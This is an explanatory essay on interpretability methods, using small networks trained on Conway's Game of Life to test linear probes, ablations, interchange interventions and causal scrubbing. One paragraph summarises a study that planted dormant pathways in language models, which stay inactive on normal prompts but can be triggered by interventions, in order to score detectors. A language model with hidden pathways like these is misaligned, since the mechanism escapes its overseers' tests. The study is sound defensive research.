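Linear probes are a common way to look for a quantity inside a network, but they are a bad test of whether a network has learned to count neighbors. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's values, chosen to predict the quantity as closely as possible, in this case N over the 512 neighborhoods. Because N is itself a weighted sum of the input cells, a probe can find it even in an untrained network. Before the ReLU, nine filters with random weights give nine weighted sums of the nine cells, and a probe can almost always recover N exactly from these.

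Pattern matchers also pass the probe test. Gilpin's layered design has 48 templates, which match the first five cells of the patch and the last four separately. If each template's probe weight is the number of live neighbors in its pattern, the probe returns N without error, even though the layer has only recorded which patch it received.

Other probes make the same predictions as that one. For example, adding 5 to the weights of the templates for the first five cells and subtracting 5 from the rest doesn't change the predictions, because every patch switches on one template from each group and the changes cancel. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes more generally that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that accuracy can't show which direction, if any, the network uses.

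The classic evidence comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task, but a probe could still recover it from the models' internal values. For a model that adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 60–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

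Testing every possible input is enough to check a network's outputs, but not to show that the network uses what a probe finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that predicts the next symbol of a random process with three hidden states. They fitted probes on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states almost perfectly. But when they shifted the network's internal values along the probe's directions, the output barely changed.

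Emneby and colleagues explain that least squares gives each independent direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny correlation. In their transformer, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, produced probes that did steer the output fairly well, although their prediction error was about 40 times as large. Emneby and colleagues had to choose the size of the penalty by testing its effect on the output, so fitting a probe alone still wouldn't have shown whether its direction steers the output.

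A poor probe score is also inconclusive. In Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network, both first-layer units are zero for a dead center with zero, one or two live neighbors, so no probe on that layer can distinguish these counts. The output doesn't depend on this distinction, because the cell stays dead in all three cases.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to report how many objects, from one to ten, an image contained. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' internal values with values from another image no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were less accurate, but the same replacement could change the answer from one object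 to two. A probe fitted to a Life network could likewise find a neighbor count that the network doesn't use, or do poorly at reading one that it does.

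## What has been found inside trained networks

Few people have published what they found inside a network trained on Life. The clearest evidence comes from a blog post about a 23-parameter network that learned to count neighbors. The largest study covers 2,560 networks, but nearly all of them learned random rules that can't be computed by counting neighbors.

### A trained network with its weights in print

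The network in *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* (2020) has two 3x3 filters and an output unit, each followed by a sigmoid. The blogger trained it on the 512 neighborhoods themselves, one at a time in random order, for 100 passes. With a cutoff of 0.5, the finished network gets all 512 right. The post lists every weight. These are the two filters, with the biases rounded and with labels that describe what each filter turns out to do:

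```
crowding filter, bias -15.24     scarcity filter, bias 8.60
 4.2063  4.2074  4.2075          -3.6498  -3.6486  -3.6481
 4.2058  0.2082  4.2068          -3.6492  -3.4376  -3.6488
 4.2066  4.2060  4.2068          -3.6483  -3.6495  -3.6493
```

Within each filter, the eight neighbor weights differ by less than 0.002. Each weight is within about 0.02% of the average, although a filter can still separate three neighbors from four with deviations of up to 14%. The number of live neighbors (N) and the state of the center cell (c) explain all but about 0.000002% of the variance in each filter's output. Training made the weights nearly equal, since the architecture didn't require it.

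The crowding filter's sum becomes positive at about 3.6 live neighbors, and the center cell hardly affects it. In the scarcity filter, the center has 94% of a neighbor's weight, and the sum is positive only if the patch contains at most two live cells. The output unit computes the sigmoid of

z = 6.78 - 15.18·(crowding) - 14.14·(scarcity),

where each word in brackets stands for that filter's value after its sigmoid. These are the values for the decisive count classes:

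| N | c | Crowding | Scarcity | z | Output | Next state in Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.99 | -7.26 | 0.001 | dead |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.82 | -4.81 | 0.008 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | -4.35 | 0.013 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 5.27 | 0.995 | live |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 4.52 | 0.989 | live |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 5.49 | 0.996 | live |
| 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.00 | -5.86 | 0.003 | dead |
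| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.00 | -6.24 | 0.002 | dead |

In the other classes, z is below -7. Rearranging the live neighbors without changing N or c moves z by less than 0.01.

A cell is therefore live at the next step when neither filter is strongly on, which means N ≤ 3 and N + c ≥ 3, the two thresholds from the first section. All three parts of the claim that a network "counts neighbors and applies thresholds" hold here: the neighbor weights are almost exactly equal, the hidden values depend almost entirely on N and c, and the cutoffs fall between the right counts.

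The blogger had also set weights for the same architecture by hand, and calls the trained ones "remarkably similar", though their signs are reversed. Each hand-set filter is on when its condition holds, and the output unit is on only if both filters are. The trained filters are instead on when their conditions fail, and either one can turn the output off. The difference is superficial, because sigmoid(-s) = 1 - sigmoid(s). The network's output stays exactly the same if you reverse the signs of a sigmoid unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, then add the old outgoing weight to the next unit's bias. Doing this to both trained filters gives outgoing weights of 15.18 and 14.14 and an output bias of -22.54, so the output unit is on only when both conditions hold.

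Bibin and Dereventsov say the two filters in their 23-parameter design extract the number of live neighbors and the cell's own state. But in the trained network, as in Springer and Kenyon's hand-built one, neither filter isolates the center cell's state. The center cell matters mainly through its contribution to the scarcity filter's count of the whole patch.

The blogger also tracked the largest and smallest neighbor weights during training. The scarcity filter's neighbor weights converged during the second of two jumps in accuracy, after which the network could fit the table. With the Adam optimizer, training usually stalled, even though the neighbor weights within each filter became nearly equal after about 100 passes. The blogger guesses that the two filters did not learn different functions. If so, those networks counted neighbors well but still got the rule wrong. Ordinary gradient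 descent at the same learning rate of 0.01 succeeded reliably in 200 passes. Ahmed and Davis used Adam throughout and had no successes in 16 runs with sigmoid units, so the optimizer may partly explain that result.

The weights probably became much more equal than the table requires because the loss keeps falling as the outputs move further from the cutoff, and unequal weights reduce that distance. This was one run of one very small network, with too few parameters to store a list of patterns. It shows that training can produce a counter, but not how often it does so or whether a network with more parameters would do the same.

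### Firing patterns in 2,560 larger networks

Gilpin studied networks with ample capacity. Each had a 3x3 layer of 100 filters followed by eleven 1x1 layers of 100 units, with about 112,000 weights and biases before the output. To get rules of varying complexity, he started from a table in which every neighborhood gives a dead cell and changed the entries to live one at a time, in random order, until all were live. He trained a network on each of the 512 resulting rules and did this for five random orders, for a total of 2,560 networks. After rounding, every network predicted its rule perfectly on test boards.

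He then ran every network on all 512 neighborhoods and marked each unit as 1 if its output was above zero and 0 otherwise. A layer's 100 marks for a given neighborhood form its firing pattern. The entropy of these patterns, in bits, measures how many different patterns a layer produces and how evenly the neighborhoods are spread across them. If every neighborhood has its own pattern, the entropy is log2(512) = 9 bits. If the neighborhoods merge into 256 pairs that each share a pattern, it is 8 bits, and if all 512 share one pattern, it is zero.

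Over all twelve layers together, the entropy was about 9 bits in every network, so every neighborhood had its own firing pattern. Early layers also had about 9 bits each, but the entropy fell in later layers as neighborhoods with the same output came to share patterns. It fell more for simple rules, whose tables are mostly dead or mostly live, than for rules with balanced tables. Gilpin compared the entropy curves with those that template matching and a layer-by-layer binary search would produce, and concluded that the trained networks mix the two, with more template matching for complicated rules.

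None of this settles whether a network counts. A layer whose firing patterns depend only on N and c can have at most 18 of them, and its entropy can be at most 3.54 bits (less than log2(18) = 4.17, because the count classes differ in size). That looks like a useful yardstick, but the hand-built networks show that entropy alone can mislead. Here is what Gilpin's measure gives for their first layers:

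| First layer | Patterns | Entropy in bits | Entropy within count classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon's two filters | 3 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Gilpin's five filters | 10 | 3.04 | 0 |
| Any layer with one pattern per count class | 18 | 3.54 | 0 |
| 140 templates, one per live neighborhood | 141 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| 48 templates for parts of the patch | 512 | 9.00 | 5.46 |

The layer of 140 templates has an entropy below 3.54 bits, even though it doesn't count anything. The 372 neighborhoods that lead to a dead cell activate none of the templates, so they all produce the same pattern, which lowers the entropy.

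High entropy doesn't rule out counting either. The design that copies each cell separately has 9 bits in its first layer, although its second layer can compute N exactly. An untrained layer can also have high entropy. By a rough calculation, 100 filters with random weights and zero biases have a better than 99% chance of producing 512 different patterns, one for each neighborhood. Gilpin found a total of about 9 bits even in networks trained on the rule under which every cell dies, which a network with all its weights at zero would get right. He attributes this to gradient descent not removing the distinctions in at least some early layers. Penalizing large weights, or randomly switching units off during training, reduced the total.

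The last column of the table is more informative. It gives the average entropy among neighborhoods that share the same N and c, and it is zero exactly when a layer's firing pattern depends only on N and c. Gilpin does not report this quantity. It would have added little for most of his networks, because the rules on his random walks are almost never outer-totalistic, apart from the constant ones at the ends. Two neighborhoods with the same N and c usually needed different outputs, so a network that kept only N and c would have failed.

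For the same reason, his finding about simple rules doesn't carry over to Life. On his walks, a rule is simple if its table has few live entries or few dead ones. Specifying a random table with 140 live entries takes about 429 bits. Life also has 140 live entries, but it can be specified in 18 bits because its output depends only on N and c. The walks contain practically no rules that are simple in this way.

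The on/off marks can also lose information that the network uses. In Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network, a live cell with three live neighbors and an overcrowded cell each switch on both filters, so only the sizes of the two values distinguish the cell that survives from the one that dies. Gilpin looked for this problem in his networks and found no two neighborhoods with different values but identical marks. But his networks had 1,200 units each, and the problem is far more likely in networks with two or three units.

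Gilpin comes closest to identifying features when he compares the entropy of whole layers with that of single units. He infers that units in later layers respond to properties that several neighborhoods share, "like the states of specific neighbors". That example concerns which neighbors are alive, not how many, and he doesn't identify any unit that detects either.

Doubling both the number of layers and the number of units per layer gave almost the same results, as did changing the optimizer and loss function. In narrow networks, by contrast, the loss fell in sudden drops between long plateaus, and those that learned their rules showed no apparent pattern under the same analysis. Gilpin considers this consistent with a random search. The small sigmoid network also learned in jumps, but its organization is obvious from its weights. Failing to find structure in a small network's firing patterns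 is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

Gilpin trained a network on Life itself and used a glider to illustrate its predictions, but he gives no entropies for that network. The article cites its supplement for training curves, repeated experiments and further plots of the firing patterns, but mentions no separate analysis of Life there. He leaves open whether networks that learn "Class IV" rules develop a distinctive structure. This group includes Life, and its rules can behave either regularly or chaotically depending on the starting board.

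### A circuit of 336 logic gates

The logic-gate network of Miotti and colleagues should be easier to interpret because every internal value is exactly 0 or 1 after training. Each gate takes two inputs and produces one output. Training sets each gate's operation but does not change the wiring.

The circuit has two parts. In the first, sixteen small groups of gates, called perception kernels, each reduce the patch to a single bit through layers of eight, four, two and one gates. In the second, an update network of 23 layers takes those sixteen bits and the cell's old state and produces the new state. The trained circuit gets all 512 neighborhoods right. Miotti and colleagues report that 336 of 3,199 gates are active, meaning that they do more than pass one input along unchanged. (The layer sizes given in the paper add up to 2,415 gates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

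Miotti and colleagues print a diagram of the learned Life circuit, but they don't identify any part of it as a counter or say what any group of gates computes. In a simpler circuit trained to produce a checkerboard, they removed the gates with no connection to the output, leaving only five of 22. They report no such pruning for Life, so some of that circuit's 336 gates may have no effect on the output.

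For comparison, a circuit that openly counts needs only 26 gates:

- Two full adders, with five gates each, add up three neighbors apiece, and a half adder with two gates adds the remaining two. Each produces a ones digit and a twos digit in binary.
- Another full adder adds the three ones digits. This gives the ones digit of N and a fourth twos digit.
- N is 2 or 3 exactly when one and only one of the four twos digits is 1. Seven gates can check this.
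- Two more gates make the cell live if that check succeeds and either the ones digit of N or the center cell is 1.

When N = 2, the ones digit is 0, so the center cell keeps its current state. When N = 3, the ones digit is 1, and the cell is live in the next step whatever its current state.

The learned circuit is about thirteen times as large, so it could contain an inefficient counter, a partial lookup table or some mixture. To find out, someone could run it on all 512 neighborhoods, record the output of each active gate, and look for gates whose output depends only on N, such as those that compute its ones digit or test whether N ≥ 3. Miotti and colleagues do not report such a test, which would take a few seconds of computing time.

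The layout narrows down where a test for three live neighbors could be. Suppose that each of the eight gates in a kernel's first layer combines the center with a different neighbor, as the paper's description suggests, and that every gate's output feeds into the next layer. The kernel's last gate then receives one bit about four of the neighbors and one bit about the other four. Deciding whether N is at least 3 requires knowing whether the first four include zero, one, two, or at least three live cells. One bit can't distinguish four cases, so no kernel can detect N ≥ 3 by itself. A kernel can compute whether N is odd, but the update network would have to build any test for three live neighbors from the outputs of several kernels.

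### Pictures of filters, and a missing study

Daniel Rapp's *Learning Game of Life with a Convolutional Neural Network* displays the 20 filters of a network trained on 9-by-9 boards but does not interpret them. They would be hard to interpret because the last layer connects each of the 81 output cells to all 20 filters at all 81 positions, which takes 131,220 weights. A filter can therefore play a different role for every output cell, and a check on 512 neighborhoods wouldn't cover the network's behavior.

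The network also did not fully learn the rule. After a couple of million training examples, it handled two common oscillators correctly but got one cell of a glider wrong at the third step. Even if its filters weighted all neighbors equally, they would be evidence about a network that only approximates Life.

The documentation for Gilpin's code, *Demonstrate and learn cellular automata using convolutional neural networks in TensorFlow*, mentions a demonstration that trains a network on Life but describes no inspection of the learned weights. The code also has an optional layer that forces filters to be radially symmetric. It is better to leave this option off when looking for counting, because it makes the four corner weights equal to each other, and likewise the four side weights, whatever the network learns.

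Two other projects connect Life with interpretability, but neither reverse-engineers a network trained on Life and checks the result against all 512 neighborhoods. The GitHub project *Interfere* trains a transformer with 25 million parameters on several variants of Life and examines it with linear probes and attention patterns. The transformer receives the whole board and the update rule as input, so 512 cases would cover only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. *ConwayNet* (2026) calls the Game of Life natively interpretable because an observer can read its structures directly off the grid. It adds a fixed rule resembling Life to the layers of ordinary neural networks, rather than studying a network trained on Life.

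A short search of arXiv and the web found no study that trains a convolutional network on Life, checks it on all 512 neighborhoods and then tests a claim about its circuit by changing internal values, though one may exist. The 23-parameter sigmoid network comes closest. It passed the full check and its weights are public, but the blog post only compares them with the hand-set ones. Someone could run the missing test in an afternoon, since the network has only two hidden units.

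## Testing circuit claims by swapping internal values

Many different circuits give the same 512 outputs, so a perfect score on the table doesn't show which one a network uses. A circuit claim specifies which internal quantities the network computes and how it combines them. It therefore implies what the output would be if one of those quantities had a different value, and a researcher can test this by overwriting the value while the network runs.

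Springer and Kenyon's hand-built network makes a convenient first case. Its hidden units are u1 = ReLU(N + 0.1c - 3) and u2 = ReLU(N + c - 2), and its output is "live" when h = ReLU(u2 - 10·u1) is above 0.5. Someone reading these weights would probably describe the circuit like this:

- u1 indicates more than three live neighbors.
- u2 indicates at least three live cells in the whole patch.
- The output is "u2 and not u1".

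The description gives the correct next state for all 512 neighborhoods because it restates the rule's two thresholds, but it describes the network slightly inaccurately.

### Removing a unit

The oldest test is ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what stops working. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Newell with introducing the term for technical systems. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) borrowed the approach from neuroscience and found that some single units mattered for a network's overall performance and others for only one class of input.

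A network can't run with a hole in it, so the researcher has to put some number in place of the unit's value. Common choices are zero, the unit's average, and its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling). Here is how many of the 512 neighborhoods the hand-built network gets wrong under each:

| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its average | Resampled (average number of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
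| u1 | 326 | 140 | 217 |
| u2 | 140 | 46 | 64 |

With u1 set to zero, nothing stops overcrowded cells from living, so the network is wrong on all 326 neighborhoods with four or more live neighbors. With u1 set to its average of 1.23, it cancels u2 everywhere and every cell dies. So the kind of error seems to depend on the value that replaces u1.

Under the circuit claim, zero means "off" for either unit, and both averages (1.23 for u1 and 2.52 for u2) are high enough to mean "on". The claim correctly predicts all 2,048 outputs across the four fixed-value ablations, so these tests reveal no errors in it.

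Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling a component's value over setting it to zero or to its average. Researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information that matters for the task. The other two methods instead show how a modified network would behave, and they can put the network in a state it never encountered in training.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant that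 the model relied on, so the 27% drop was not good evidence that they store something about the capitals.

### Swapping values between two neighborhoods

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces a unit's value with the value it has on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. To test the claim that some internal location holds the sum of the first two, we can run the network on 1, 2, 3 but overwrite that location with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the claim is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A probe could find the sum at a location that the rest of the network ignores, but the claim would fail this test because the output would stay at 6.

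Geiger and colleagues point out that if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, this proves the claim about that location. Inputs of three digits from 0 to 9 form a million pairs. Life's 512 neighborhoods form 512 × 512 = 262,144 ordered pairs, and a computer can run them all in about a second.

For the hand-built network, take u1 from patch A and u2 from patch B. The claim predicts "live" exactly when A has at most three live neighbors and B has at least three live cells. This is what the network actually outputs, with the number of neighborhoods of each kind in brackets:

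| | B has 0 to 2 live cells, u2 = 0 (46) | B has 3 live cells, u2 = 1 (84) | B has 4 or more, u2 = 2 to 7 (382) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has N ≤ 2, or N = 3 and a dead center, u1 = 0 (130) | dead | live | live |
| A has N = 3 and a live center, u1 = 0.1 (56) | dead | **dead** | live |
| A has N ≥ 4, u1 ≥ 1 (326) | dead | dead | dead |

In the bottom row, u1 subtracts at least 10 and u2 is at most 7, so the cell always dies, as predicted. The claim fails only in the bold table entry, which contains 56 × 84 = 4,704 pairs, or 1.8% of the total.

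Here is one of those pairs:

```
patch A (u1 = 0.1)      patch B (u2 = 1)
     1 1 1                  0 1 0
     0 1 0                  0 1 0
     0 0 0                  0 0 1
```

Both patches produce a live cell on their own. But the mixture gives h = ReLU(1 - 10·0.1) = 0, which means "dead".

The cause is the center weight of 0.1 in the first filter. When a live cell has three live neighbors, this weight makes u1 equal 0.1 even though the cell isn't overcrowded, and that subtracts 1 from u2. Normally u2 is 2 for such a patch, which leaves h = 1. In the mixed state u2 is only 1, so h = 0.

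An accurate description needs three levels for each unit:

- u1 subtracts nothing if N ≤ 2, or if N = 3 and the center is dead. It subtracts 1 if N = 3 and the center is live, and at least 10 if N ≥ 4.
- u2 supplies nothing for up to two live cells in the patch, 1 for three, and at least 2 for more.
- The output is "live" if anything remains after the subtraction.

This claim passes on all 262,144 pairs. It is more accurate than "u2 and not u1" but harder to read.

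Small changes to the weights can make the simple claim pass on many more or fewer pairs without changing the table. With a center weight of zero in the first filter, u1 doesn't leak and the claim passes on every pair. With a center weight of 1/2 and an outgoing weight of -2, the network gives the same h as the original for all 512 neighborhoods, but the claim fails on 34,888 pairs, or 13.3%. Four live neighbors around a dead center subtract only 2 in this version, which isn't enough to cancel u2 when patch B has five or more live cells. A test that only checks outputs for ordinary inputs can't distinguish these versions.

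The same test works on the trained 23-parameter network with sigmoid units. The claim is that its crowding filter indicates more than three live neighbors, its scarcity filter indicates fewer than three live cells in the patch, and the cell is live when neither is on. The crowding filter never exceeds 0.09 when it should be off and never falls below 0.82 when it should be on. For the scarcity filter, these limits are 0.11 and 0.78. With these values, the formula for z from the previous section gives more than 3.8 whenever both filters should be off and less than -4 whenever either should be on. The claim therefore holds on all 262,144 pairs, which makes the trained network easier to describe in this respect than the one people designed.

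Swapping single units can be misleading when a network spreads one quantity over several, such as a neighbor count split between two unequal filters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes distributed interchange interventions, which swap a quantity that spans several units.

### Should impossible states count?

In the hand-built network, u1 takes 12 different values over the table and u2 takes 8, which makes 96 combinations. Only 13 of them occur when both units see the same patch. Of the 262,144 swaps, 205,058 (78%) produce one of the other 83 combinations, and all 4,704 failures are among these swaps, so it is unclear whether these failures matter.

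The argument for ignoring them is that no board of any size can put the network in those states. The description "u2 and not u1" correctly describes everything the network does without interference. The leak of 0.1 makes sense only together with a u2 of 2, and separating the two creates a situation that the designers had no reason to handle.

Experimental evidence also suggests that unnatural states can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common interventions often push a network outside its normal range of states. The paper distinguishes harmless cases, where the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, from "pernicious" ones, where the unnatural state activates normally inactive pathways. It also proves that swapping single coordinates will eventually create unnatural states unless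 the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. The 13 states of the Life network are far from filling such a box.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built dormant pathways into four language models. The pathways did nothing on any normal test prompt, but some interventions activated them. The researchers trained an algorithm to find interventions that changed a model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were visible in single units, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways would have counted these successes as evidence about the model's ordinary mechanism.

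Liu and Chen's method for detecting such cases was least reliable when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. The state u1 = 0.1 and u2 = 1 is an example, since both values are common but cannot occur together.

But if we throw out all the unnatural states, we can no longer distinguish some substantially different claims. Suppose a rival claim says that u2 indicates exactly three or four live cells in the patch, instead of at least three. The two claims always agree on ordinary inputs, because a patch with at most three live neighbors can't have more than four live cells. They also agree on all 57,086 swaps that produce natural states. Over the full set of pairs, however, the rival fails 52,320 times (20%) and the original fails 4,704 times. The filter shows that u2 does stay on for five or more cells, so the test that includes unnatural states favors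 the more accurate claim.

Grant and colleagues argue that the harm from swaps that produce unnatural states depends on the claim being made. A researcher can report results for both kinds of swap in the hand-built network, with no failures in the 57,086 that produce natural states and 4,704 in the 205,058 that don't. These failures count only against claims about what each unit contributes, and don't affect any prediction about real boards.

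### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one part of a claim at a time. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test a whole claim at once and give it a single score. The researcher writes the claim as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. An algorithm then works backward from the output, replacing each part's value with one from a random input that is equivalent under the claim. If a part is unimportant under the claim, the replacement can come from any input. If the claim is right, the network should perform as well as before.

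For a neighborhood that produces a live cell, the claim "u2 and not u1" allows u1 to come from any of the 186 neighborhoods with at most three live neighbors, and u2 from any of the 466 with at least three live cells. Of these 86,676 combinations, the same 4,704 (5.4%) fail. Neighborhoods that produce a dead cell never fail, so the scrubbed network is right 98.5% of the time over the whole table.

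Scrubbing can also distinguish a counting network from a pattern matcher. If the claim is that every hidden unit depends only on N and c, the algorithm may replace each unit's value with its value on a random neighborhood from the same count class, drawn separately for each unit. This changes nothing in the hand-built counting networks, because their units are constant within a class.

The network with 140 templates does badly when the templates are swapped separately. Each of the 56 templates for a dead center with three live neighbors has a 1 in 56 chance of being on after its swap. All 56 are therefore off with probability (55/56)^56, or about 36%, and the network then wrongly predicts that the cell stays dead. The figure is almost the same for the other two classes of neighborhood whose center should be alive in the next step. Swapping the whole layer together wouldn't reveal this problem,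 because it would replace one matching template with another from the same class.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Its most detailed claim about the network recovered 72% of the performance, on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with the correct answers shuffled. For a language model's ability to continue repeated text, a first claim recovered 35% and a revised one recovered 86%.

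The post lists several limitations of scrubbing. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can only make swaps that the data provide. The second limitation doesn't apply to Life, where the data include every possible input. Scrubbing can also accept a claim that leaves out something important, such as when the omitted part normally hurts performance.

### A convolutional network with a hidden rule

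The researcher Stephen Casper trained a convolutional network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes by a rule he knew but kept secret, and he challenged others to work it out. According to a comment under Redwood Research's post, two entrants, Marius and Stefan, used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solution.

They found that the network compares each image with a particular handwritten "1" and with its negative, which has black and white swapped. The image gets one label if it clearly resembles either, and the other label if it resembles neither, a rule that Casper confirmed. Of the 200 units in the layer they studied, 48 respond to the "1", 31 respond to the negative, and 121 do nothing.

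Their first ablation set the detectors for the negative to zero, which pushed almost every image into the same class because these units normally contribute a negative amount even when they detect nothing. Setting each unit to its lowest value on the data instead worked as expected. In the scrubbing test, they simultaneously replaced every unit's value with one from an image that their claim treated as similar. The network kept 93–94% of its original labels.

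This network works much like the trained sigmoid network for Life. Both effectively check whether a score falls inside a window, using one detector for each side of the window and a default answer when neither detector is on. But nobody can run every possible image through this network, so the 93–94% is an estimate from a dataset. The rest could come from errors in the claim, and the test doesn't show where those errors are.

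### More than one circuit

More than one claim about a circuit may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible way of removing parts of this network and found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each subnetwork had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

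They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so even perfect results on swaps didn't single out one algorithm. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network and fell when the network had to compute several functions at once.

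Gilpin's hand-built Life network shows a mild form of this. Eight connections run from its five filters to its two detectors, so there are 256 ways to keep or cut them. Exactly eight of these leave all 512 outputs unchanged, because the connection from a3 to q and the two from a4 are optional and the other five are necessary. All eight circuits contain those five connections, and only the smallest has no others, so choosing the smallest gives a unique circuit.

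Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. Either unit alone explains the outputs perfectly, and the two explanations are equally small. Changing one unit at a time resolves this. If the input is off and a researcher switches B on, the output turns on, which an explanation containing only A can't account for.

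Later work found similar results in language models, so this is not peculiar to tiny networks. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons that could change a model's answer to a two-step question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a network must contain several faithful circuits with little overlap, because so many subsets of its connections add up to nearly the same result.

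Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a network can have several explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different parts can be interchangeable in function, which suggests they are versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network, but they think the usual criteria are too weak to establish how it really works.

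### What a valid explanation has to satisfy

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues proposed stricter criteria. They trained a small transformer on 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions. The network was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the conditions and its second tries different combinations of values.

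To judge such an explanation, they split the network and the explanation into matching steps. They also need two translations, one from the network's numbers to the explanation's symbols and one back again. The explanation then has to meet four conditions on nearly all inputs:

1. Running the explanation from the start up to any step gives the same symbols as the network has at that point.
2. Each step of the explanation, given the network's own symbols from the step before, produces the correct next symbols.
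3. Replacing the network's first steps with those of the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

The second condition doesn't guarantee the first, because small errors in separate steps can add up. Palumbo and colleagues estimate the error rates from a test set, but in Life a researcher can calculate them exactly.

The claim "u2 and not u1" can meet all four conditions with no errors if a u1 below 1 is translated as "not crowded" and "not crowded" is translated back as 0. Every replacement then gives the network exactly 0 or 1, so the leak never appears. But u1 can also be 0.1 when the cell isn't crowded. If "not crowded" were translated back as 0.1 and "at least three live cells" as 1, h would be 0 for all 140 live neighborhoods, and the network would output "dead" for everything. Whether the claim passes therefore depends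 on the translation, while running all the swaps tests every value the units can take. Palumbo and colleagues say that their conditions may not be sufficient in all cases.

### Whether lessons from Life carry over

In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, someone asked what an interpretability tool for Life would look like. Another commenter objected that Life tells us little about whether networks trained on the physical world are interpretable, because those networks may well reflect the world's many repeated structures, such as trees and cars, and Life has no such connection to the world. A third commenter replied that Life also has many recurring patterns, which programs use to speed up simulations.

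The objection was about Life itself, but it applies at least as strongly to networks that learn a single step of the rule. Their input is only nine cells, and they never need to represent a glider or a real-world object such as a tree. Finding a neighbor counter in a Life network is therefore no reason to expect one in a language model.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, writes in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that he doesn't think anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, and he doubts that anyone will. If he's right, exact tests like those above work only on toy networks, where they are least needed.

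Life is useful for checking the methods. Springer and Kenyon chose it partly because an exact solution is known, which isn't true of vision. Palumbo and colleagues say that small networks have been valuable for developing techniques even when they have no practical use. If a method gives the wrong answer about two hidden units whose weights we can inspect, there is little reason to trust it on a network with billions of weights. Similarly, Liu and Chen planted pathways in language models because they needed to know the right answer to score a detector.

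The evidence so far supports this reply better for methods than for circuits. The choice of replacement value changed the result of an ablation in the hand-built Life network, in Casper's digit classifier and in Yavuz's language model. Researchers also found several valid circuits first in tiny networks and then in larger ones. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects such problems to disappear in larger networks should have to show why.

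A complete set of swaps can also show how much a sample would miss. In larger networks, researchers can run only some of the possible pairs. With 100 random pairs, they would have a 16% chance of seeing no failure in the claim "u2 and not u1", and with 1,000 pairs they would almost certainly see one. Both samples would probably miss a flaw that affected one pair in a million. Researchers could rule out such a flaw only by running every pair, which is possible only in networks as small as these.
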